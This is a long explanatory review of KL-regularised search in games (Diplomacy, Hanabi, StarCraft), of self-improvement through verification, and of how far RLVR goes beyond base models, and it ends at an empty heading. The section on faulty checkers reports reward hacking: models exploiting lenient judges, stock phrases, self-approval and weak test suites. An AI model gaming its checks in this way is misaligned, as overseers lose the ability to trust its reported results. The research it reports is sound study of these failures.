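Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed a method called piKL that rewards a policy for doing well and charges it for departing from human play. The policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

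Here $Q(a)$ is the expected value of action $a$, and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would take it, according to a model trained by imitation. The second sum is the KL divergence. It is zero when $\pi$ and $\tau$ are identical and grows as $\pi$ favours actions that people rarely take. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Developers of language models use a similar KL penalty in reinforcement learning, with an earlier version of the model in place of $\tau$.

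At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't bring any gain. This requires $Q(a) - \lambda\log(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ to be the same for every action, and rearranging gives

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

The system chooses each action with a probability proportional to its human probability times a factor that grows with the action's value. Suppose people take one action 90% of the time and another 10%, and the first has value 0 and the second has value 1. The system will then take the second action more than 10% of the time.

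| $\lambda$ | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

If the two actions were equally good, the probabilities would stay at 90% and 10% for every $\lambda$ above zero. The formula therefore keeps the human probabilities when the choice is only a convention, and shifts them when people are making a serious mistake.

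In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, so piKL works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the value of each player's actions from the others' play so far, then applies the formula to get a policy for each player. It averages these policies over many rounds.

In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with $\lambda = 0.1$ predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it was stronger and more human-like than the same search without a penalty. But the gain in strength was small. Against a mixed pool of programs, piKL scored 32.9% and the search without a penalty scored 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The search without a penalty also relied on human data, because it considered only moves that the imitation model had proposed.

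### Stronger and more human at once

AlphaGo Zero's search rule already works approximately like a KL penalty that keeps the search near the network's own move probabilities. Jacob and colleagues used this rule with networks that predict human moves: three of the Maia networks for chess, and a network they trained on about 73,000 professional games for Go. The search examined only 50 positions per move.

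| Players predicted | Network alone | Network with search, best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The searching versions also won more than 85% of their games against the networks alone. Search helped most in predicting the strongest chess players, probably because those players look further ahead. With the weakest penalty tested, search predicted people's moves less accurately than the network alone. The team did not play these programs against people, so the win rates show an improvement over imitation but not whether the programs can beat the best humans.

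Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Partners exchange a limited number of hints and try to play cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation model on about 236,000 two-player games with an average score of 15.9, then let both partners search with different penalties for departing from the model's play.

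| Penalty $\lambda$ | Human moves predicted | Score when sampling | Score when taking the top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 25.3% | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 | 22.9 |
| 10 | About the same as imitation | 15.2 | 22.0 |
| Imitation alone | 63.6% | 8.8 | 19.7 |

The imitation model did much worse than the people it had learned from when it sampled its moves, because sampling sometimes picked bad moves and a team that makes three invalid plays scores zero. When it always took its top choice, it beat the average of those people, which is another case of denoising. Search with a light penalty for departing from human play did better still.

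Search with no penalty for departing from human play did worse than search with a light one. The search relied on a learned estimate of the hidden cards and assumed that the partner would play like the imitation model, and both became less reliable as play moved away from the human style. When only one partner searched and the program calculated the card probabilities exactly, search without a penalty scored 23.5. Much of the penalty's benefit therefore seems to have come from keeping the search in situations where its models were reliable, rather than from human conventions being unbeatable.

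Human-regularised reinforcement learning also prevents most zero scores in harder versions of Hanabi. According to *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), imitation agents scored zero in 70.92% of three-player games. After reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from human play, they scored zero in 0.27%. All these scores come from programs playing with other programs, so they don't show how well the agents would play with people.

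### Diplodocus and Cicero

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of an agent called Diplodocus, which were trained using piKL inside self-play and tested against people. The agent models the other players as behaving like people, with a range of $\lambda$ values because some people stick to habit more than others. For its own moves after the first turn, it uses $\lambda = 0.0001$, which comes close to maximising its own score.

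Starting from human data and then training freely was much less effective than staying close to human play throughout training. Against a mixed population of programs, DORA scored 13%, and a similar agent that began from human games scored 15%. Keeping the human model as the source of candidate moves throughout self-play raised the score to 20%. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Agents that weren't kept close to human play drifted away from it during training, even when they had started from human games.

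Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, played in a 200-game tournament. Each game had one program and six humans, and each of the four programs played 50 games.

| Player | Rank among 43 with at least five games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalty in training | 1 | 27% |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% |
| Diplodocus, weaker penalty in training | 3 | 26% |
| Agent trained to exploit an imitation model | 6 | 23% |
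| DORA | 32 | 13% |

The standard errors were 4 points for Diplodocus and 6 for the best-ranked human, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people in it. Diplodocus played at least at expert level, and DORA clearly didn't. Three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

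Full Diplomacy includes private conversation, and conventions matter even more there, since a program that invented its own language in self-play could not negotiate with people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022. Its language model learned from nearly 13 million messages in human games. A separate planning system used piKL to predict each player's moves from the board and the conversation, and to choose Cicero's own. The language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. The team chose this design so that Cicero's messages could be better than the human ones it had learned from.

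Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league with five-minute negotiation turns. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. These results were strong, but they did not establish that Cicero could beat the best Diplomacy players.

### StarCraft and the problem of exploration

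In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues found human data critical for AlphaStar, their 2019 system for playing StarCraft II, a video game about building bases and armies. This was true even though human conventions should matter much less in StarCraft II, which is a two-player zero-sum game in its usual competitive form.

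The difficulty is exploration. An agent has about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step, and a strategy can take thousands of steps to succeed. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training will push it back to ground units. Random experiments are very unlikely to produce a complete, competent air strategy.

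The team first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 games by players in the top 22%, then 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. The imitation agents had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players but far below the players in the second set. Reinforcement learning then raised the ratings to between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of StarCraft II's three races AlphaStar played, which put it above 99.8% of ranked players. The European server had about 90,000 ranked players, so well over a hundred could still have been better.

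AlphaStar also used human data during reinforcement learning. A KL penalty discouraged it from departing from the imitation policy, and it sometimes earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings. The team measured each contribution in a smaller experiment with one map and one race, using a rating scale where a program that never acts gets zero.

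| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 1400 |
| The same, with human strategies as well | 1540 |

The game's built-in "very easy" opponent was rated 418 on this scale, so the agent without human data had learned almost nothing useful. Most of the gain over imitation came from continuing to use human play during reinforcement learning, as in Diplomacy. But the experiment stopped after 10 billion steps and doesn't show what an agent without human data would achieve with much more training or a better way to explore.

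### Dota 2 and poker

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, without training on human games. A match takes about 20,000 decisions, so exploration is hard too. The developers made it easier by rewarding intermediate results, such as collecting resources, as well as winning (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). They used their own knowledge of the game to choose these rewards. They also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, including the order in which characters bought items, and varied the conditions of the training games. Over ten months, the program played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

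In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, counting those its opponents abandoned. The matches used only 17 of the game's 117 characters. OpenAI Five's five teammates were copies of one network and shared information freely, so in game-theoretic terms each match had only two sides. OpenAI Five is good evidence that a system trained by self-play can beat the best human players without learning from their game records, though human expertise still shaped its training.

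Pluribus, a 2019 poker program by Brown and Sandholm, is a more surprising exception because it plays six-player games. It started from random play and used no human data. After each simulated hand, it worked out how much better or worse it would have done with every other action, and made the better ones more likely. During real games it also searched for a better strategy than the one it had prepared. The main training took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

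In 10,000 hands against groups of five elite professionals, Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per hundred hands. The standard error was 2.5, so its exact advantage is uncertain, but luck alone would be unlikely to produce a profit this large. The Cicero team suggest that self-play from scratch may work in six-player poker because players have few opportunities to cooperate. If so, the number of players matters less than whether they need each other's help.

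### What computing power can replace

When human data mainly helps a program explore, more computing power may be able to replace it. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with enough computation, an agent reached superhuman level in one-on-one games of Generals.io, an online strategy game, without human demonstrations or rewards for intermediate results. The agent held the top place on the public ranking for two months and beat the strongest humans. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, so this doesn't settle whether AlphaStar could have succeeded without human games.

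More computing power can't make up for missing information about conventions, because self-play contains no evidence of which one people use. For example, *SPACeR* (2025) points out that self-play can produce driving policies that are robust but unpredictable to human drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares simulated drivers trained with and without a penalty for departing from human behaviour. Both learned to drive about equally well, but those without the penalty moved steadily further from human driving as training continued. A test in which every car runs the same program would miss most of the danger of this drift.

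The same penalty can weaken a system if people overlook the best action. Suppose the best move has a value of 1, the usual move has a value of 0, and people find the best move once in a million times. The formula gives the best move a probability of only about 0.015% at $\lambda = 0.2$, but 99.8% at $\lambda = 0.05$. If the human model gives the move zero probability, it stays at zero for any positive $\lambda$. In Hanabi, a light penalty helped, but raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10 lowered the top-choice score from 23.7 to 22.0.

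Poker players may have undervalued "donk betting", which means opening a round with a bet after ending the previous round by matching someone else's bet. Professionals traditionally regard it as a mistake, but the poker AI Pluribus does it far more often than they do. A strong enough penalty during training for departing from professional play would have removed this habit.

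## How can a model improve by checking its own answers?

Outside board games, there are usually no rules that determine a winner, so something else has to judge a model's attempts. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Solving a hard sudoku can take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks contains every digit once. A model that solves one sudoku in ten can therefore collect correct solutions, as long as it makes many attempts and a checker discards the failures. Training on those solutions should make it a better solver.

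### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains by judging its own answers. They define the generation-verification gap as

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

where $f$ is the model that writes the answers, $g$ is the model that judges them, and $J(f)$ is the average quality of $f$'s answers. $J(f_g)$ is the average quality after a filter has dropped the answers that $g$ scored badly, or given them less weight. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

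Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a problem and 30 are correct. It keeps the 40 it rates highest, and 20 of those are correct. The share of correct answers has risen from 30% to 50%, so the gap is 20 points. If the model's ratings were random, about 30% of the answers it kept would be correct and the gap would be about zero.

Song and colleagues tested base models from several families, sampling 128 answers to each question. The table shows their results for the Qwen-2 family on trivia questions and 4×4 sudokus.

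| Model size (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | +0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | +0.3 | 8.8% | +17.0 |

The largest model almost tripled its sudoku accuracy by filtering its answers, while the smaller ones gained nothing. A model has to be able to check a sudoku to benefit, even though checking a 4×4 grid is easy in principle. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining text contains many examples of people checking mathematics and few of people checking sudokus. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models mostly gained nothing from filtering, while medium and large ones gained if they wrote out their reasoning before scoring an answer. The relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement, grew steadily with the computation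 used in pretraining. The gain was larger when a better model judged the answers and smaller when a better model wrote them, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot.

Trivia showed almost no gap, presumably because a model that has never learned a fact can't recognise it either. But Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that a gap can open while a model is learning a fact. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could recall it, and the gap usually closed as they saw the fact more often. A factual gap may therefore exist only for facts that a model has half learned. The sudoku gap has a more lasting cause, since finding a solution takes more work than checking one.

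### Repeating the process

To turn the gap into lasting improvement, developers sample many answers to each problem, keep those that pass the check, train the model to predict them, and repeat the process with the new model. The training step is ordinary imitation, but the model imitates its own best answers, much as AlphaGo Zero imitated moves that its search had improved. Reinforcement learning is similar, but it also lowers the probability of answers that fail.

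When Song and colleagues ran this loop on school mathematics problems, with each model judging its own answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It shrank about as quickly for larger models as for smaller ones. The models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but fewer when allowed many, probably because they had rejected rare correct answers. Some of the apparent progress came from the models learning to write answers in the required format.

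How long a model can keep improving this way depends on what checks its answers. An outside checker, such as a proof checker, software tests or a laboratory experiment, adds information the model doesn't have. For example, running a program can reveal that it crashes even though the model was confident it would work. When a model judges its own answers, or treats its most common answer as correct, it uses only information it already has.

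### Why a model's own judgement runs out

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes self-improvement as sharpening, which makes a model more likely to give the answers it rates highest. Sharpening can make the model's hidden knowledge easier to use, but it creates no new knowledge.

A model that picks the most likely word at each step can miss its most probable complete answer. Suppose it starts with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. After "yes" it continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each complete "yes" answer has a probability of 20%. After "no" it always continues in the same way, so that complete answer has a probability of 40%. Picking word by word would give a "yes" answer. The model can find the "no" answer by writing many answers and comparing their total probabilities. Training on that answer then lets the model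 produce it in one attempt.

This only helps if the answers a model finds probable tend to be right. In experiments by Huang and colleagues they often were, and choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers improved accuracy on many tasks. The cost depends on how often the model already produces its own best-rated answer. Huang and colleagues measure this with

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\,|\,x)}\right]$$

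where $y^*(x)$ is the answer to prompt $x$ that the base model rates highest and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability of sampling it. If that probability is one in a thousand for every prompt, $C$ is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores answers needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to $C$. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can do better in favourable cases, but it is still looking for the answer that the base model already prefers.

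Agreement among answers has a similar limit. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed training that gives a reward of 1 to the model's most common answer and 0 to every other. If the common answer currently has probability $p$, the piKL formula from Diplomacy, with popularity in place of the value of a move and $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$, raises it to

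$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer's probability rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but He and colleagues prove that the probability of the most common answer still converges to 100%, whether that answer is right or wrong, as long as it remains the most common.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases the model became more confident in its original answer, and in three its answer switched between right and wrong. On a large set of problems, rewarding the majority answer worked as well at first as rewarding the correct one, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 training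 steps.

The early success is surprising because many of the majority answers are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were correct. When a model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them don't match the wrong majority answer, so they correctly get no reward. As training makes the answers more alike, the wrong ones come to match the majority and get rewarded.

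A model that judges itself can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one network both wrote responses and checked them against a list of requirements. Without safeguards, it learned to approve almost everything, and its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 training steps.

A little outside information can prevent much of this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a proof checker tested each majority answer before the model received a reward, and the model did almost as well as one trained on known correct answers. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that models got past the usual plateau after learning to criticise solutions with the help of reference solutions. Those reference solutions were new information, so the result does not show that a model can improve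 indefinitely by itself.

### Why learning to judge can beat copying

Developers often collect pairs of answers, ask people which one is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This usually works better than training the language model directly on the pairs, which is surprising because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the choices it was trained on. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods have the same best solution under idealised conditions.

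One proposed explanation for why it helps to train a judge first is that a simple judge takes fewer examples to learn than a complicated writer. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing a route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Once training has found a simple judge that fits the data, reinforcement learning has to consider only the policies that do well by that judge, whereas direct training has to choose among all policies, including many that fit the examples by coincidence.

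Swamy and colleagues tested this by training models to summarise text with two methods, only one of which used a separate reward model. Both methods used the same data, starting model and training algorithm, but the one with the reward model won about 10 to 12 percentage points more of its comparisons. A reward model much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries worked almost as well as one of equal size, which suggests that good summaries are easier to recognise than to write.

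If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. To test this, the researchers asked for summaries of only two words, and the advantage shrank to about one point. In another test, they scored summaries by how many words each shared, in order, with a reference summary. A judge then needs to know the reference text, and anyone who knows it can write it out. In this test, the reward model gave no advantage.

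These are good tests because the explanation could easily have failed them. But they cover one kind of task and fairly small models, and direct training on pairs differs slightly from imitation because it also uses the worse answers. The theory predicts that the advantage would vanish with unlimited data. It explains how reinforcement learning gets more out of limited human judgements, but a reward model trained on those judgements can still miss what the judges miss.

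### When the checker is wrong

Harder problems need more accurate checkers because a smaller share of the model's answers are right. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of a million answers, it accepts 1,000 right ones and 9,990 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. If it instead accepts 0.01% of the wrong answers, only about 100 wrong ones get through, and about 91% of the accepted answers are right. But if only one answer in a million is right, a checker with that same 0.01% error rate accepts about 100 wrong answers for each right one, so only about 1% of the accepted answers are right.

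The results of later rounds depend on which wrong answers the checker accepts. The table shows the results for the 1% checker, assuming each new model exactly reproduces the mix of answers that the checker last accepted.

| | Share right if errors are random | Share right if the checker always accepts the same wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| After one round | 9.1% | 9.1% |
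| After two rounds | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| After three rounds | 99.9% | 9.1% |

Right answers pass every round. If the checker's errors are random, a wrong answer passes each round only by chance, but if the errors are repeatable, a wrong answer that passes the first round passes all the others. Reinforcement learning can do worse than the last column shows, because a trick that fools the checker may work on every problem, whereas each right answer takes work to find.

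Gupta and Joshi found the same pattern across the studies they reviewed. In one, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. In another, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Language models used as judges have shown this weakness even when no one introduced it deliberately. One accepted the stock opening "Thought Process:" so readily that 94% of the trained model's outputs became that phrase.

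A more accurate judge reduces the problem but may not remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training under a weak and a strong judge in medicine and science, with a panel of other models as the reference. Under the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Under the strong judge, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the panel still rejected some of the newly rewarded work. Software tests can also accept wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a popular coding benchmark in which, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests.

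### Training without a filter

A model that trains on its own output without checking it can get steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose a useful phrase appears once in every 1,000 sentences, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 37%. If none does, a successor trained only on those sentences would probably never use the phrase, and neither would the models after it. Rare words, styles and ideas therefore disappear first. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome also depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains in the mix and how the amount of training data changes.

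Machine-written text can be useful for training, though model collapse is a good argument against using it carelessly. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked selection of synthetic examples was much better training material than the unchecked examples, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written ones. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds, in a simple statistical model, that the benefit depends on the checker's bias as well as on how strictly it selects. Filtering can also reduce variety, as it did when Song and colleagues' models judged their own outputs.

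### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that searches for better programs and checks them automatically. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each proposed program. A language model then suggests changes to some of the better programs found so far, and the evaluator runs and scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct programs with top scores go back into the database. The system also keeps some programs that differ from the top scorers, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

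The language model doesn't change during this process. The programs in the database improve, and each new suggestion starts from ones that may already be better than anything the model could write unaided. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method applied twice. It has also improved data-centre scheduling and circuit design, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents.

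People still do a lot of the work of defining what counts as a good answer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state, and adjusting the score until it led to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve searches so persistently that it will find any difference between what the evaluator measures and what users want.

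Several newer systems use the same idea. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Others also train the language model on the problem while they search, as *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) describes. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) reports that teams of agents improved quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. The agents ran on Gemini 4 and made some quantum operations up to 290 times more efficient, according to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times*. They also proved the algorithms correct in Lean, a proof checker.

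### Checking what no person could have written

A model that improves by checking its own answers can surpass the best humans only if the check stays valid on answers that no person could have produced. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) gives an example. The simplest version of the problem asks how many ones fit in a grid of zeros and ones if no two rows and two columns may have ones at all four places where they cross. In a 3×3 grid, the most is six. In a large grid, the maximum may be unknown, but a computer can still count the ones and test every pair of rows for a violation. If a model finds a grid that passes and has more ones than any known valid grid of that size, it has set a record, and nobody needs to understand how it found the grid to confirm this.

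Judges that learned from human work can become less reliable as the model approaches the level where their help would matter most. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. He et al. contrast this with software checks: "A compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves". That is true of a compiler, which applies the rules of a programming language, but less true of a test suite, whose writers could only test for mistakes they thought of.

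Even with a valid check, filtering gives a model nothing to learn from if it has no chance of producing a right answer, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create that chance. A graded score makes this less of an obstacle because it measures how close an attempt came. If the goal is to fit as many 1s as possible into a grid, for example, a grid with one more 1 than the last is progress even if it is far from the record. AlphaEvolve-style systems can therefore reach a new result through many small improvements. A checker that only accepts or rejects finished answers doesn't measure this progress, so developers have to supply easier problems that lead up to the hard one.

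## Does reinforcement learning take language models beyond their pretrained base?

Reinforcement learning mostly makes a language model reliable at things its base model could already do occasionally. Some researchers infer that the base model limits what this training can achieve. But making each step of a long task more reliable can take a model from almost never completing the task to routinely completing it, and any limit set by the base model may still be well above what people can do.

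### One step of RLVR

In each step of RLVR, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, to every problem in a batch, and the verifier gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. The training algorithm then compares every answer with the rest of its group. In a widely used algorithm called GRPO, answer $i$ receives the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

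where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the words in answers with positive scores and lowers the probability of the words in answers with negative ones. The updated model then writes answers to the next batch of problems.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such a problem adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. The same happens when all eight are right.

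A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8% chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of eight. In the other 99.2% of groups, the problem contributes effectively nothing to training. This is the main theoretical reason to expect sharpening, in which training makes answers the model could already produce more likely but adds no new ones. But the argument applies to one problem at a time, and training on other problems can still change the model's chance of solving this one.

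### When the base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR by giving each version many attempts at every problem. The mathematics experiments started from the base versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. Their six benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems to the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. The experiments on programming and on problems with diagrams started from models that developers had already fine-tuned.

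With one attempt per problem, the models trained with RLVR did better than their base models. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than its RL-trained version's when each had 128 attempts per problem.

A hypothetical test with two problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model solves each problem in 5% of attempts. After training, the model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the other.

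| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 32 | 81% | 50% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues saw something similar. On Minerva, training increased the number of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved almost every time, but also the number it never solved. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

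A model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by bad reasoning, which would overstate the base model's ability. The researchers therefore read the solutions to grade-school problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they set aside one ambiguous case, the figures were five of six and four of six. The samples are small, but luck doesn't seem to explain the base model's coverage. The programming results followed the same pattern, and passing a full set of software tests by guessing is very hard.

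Several other checks supported sharpening. The base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could solve. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this test covered only two problems. Training makes a model's answers less varied, so the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. That recovered only part of the lost coverage.

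By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on that much stronger model's written reasoning, beat its own base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning, while current RLVR stays within the base model's range. But DeepSeek had trained R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, so some of what the smaller model learned may have come from RL on a larger model.

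### The cost of consistency in agents

Pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics and programming, which favours base models in both areas. Reinforcement learning might matter more for agents, which use software tools over many steps. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 pairs of open models from four families, each pair made up of a base model and the finished version its developer had released. The three benchmarks covered calling software functions in the right order, buying a specified product in a simulated online shop (WebShop), and general tool use.

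Base models are unfamiliar with the format these tests require for tool calls, so the team gave them a simple harness, software that explains the format in the prompt and converts the model's text into commands. The harness contained no solved examples. On the function-calling test, the average share of tasks that eight base models solved within 32 attempts rose from 15% to 49% with the harness. Much of what looks like missing ability in a base model can therefore be unfamiliarity with the test's format.

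Oh and colleagues measure how much a model benefits from retries:

$$S(K) = \frac{\text{pass@}K - m}{1-\text{pass@}1}$$

where $m$ is the average of pass@$k$ over every $k$ from 1 to $K-1$. The sharpening tax is the base model's $S(K)$ minus the finished model's. At 128 attempts it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. This doesn't mean that the base model solved more tasks in all 36. If both models eventually solve 90% of tasks but the finished one gets there in two attempts, the tax is positive even though coverage is equal. The pass@k curves give more direct evidence, and in most settings the base model did overtake the finished one.

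The largest gaps were in the Gemma 4 family. With 128 attempts at each shopping task, the 31-billion-parameter base model solved more than 85% of the tasks, while the finished version solved 56%.

| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The finished model is the better choice for a shopping assistant, because the base model failed every task at least once. For someone who needs only one success and can check the results, the base model is better, since it moved ahead after about three attempts. The smallest Gemma 4 pair was an exception, with the finished model still ahead after 128 attempts.

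These results have two limits. Oh and colleagues tested the finished models with thinking mode off, so the models didn't write out long reasoning before acting, and much of what RLVR teaches is how to use such reasoning well. When they reran two model pairs on the function-calling benchmark with thinking on, the finished models improved, but the base models still caught up. The developers also haven't disclosed their full training recipes, which may combine fine-tuning on demonstrations, training on preferences and reinforcement learning, so the tax can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

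A smaller experiment did isolate reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, but its success rate within 128 attempts fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. They then repeated the training with a higher temperature for puzzles the model kept failing and a lower one for puzzles it had mastered. This version reached 61.1% with one attempt and 69.7% with 128, so some of the drop at 128 attempts was avoidable, although the rate was still lower than before training.

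### Evidence that training can add something

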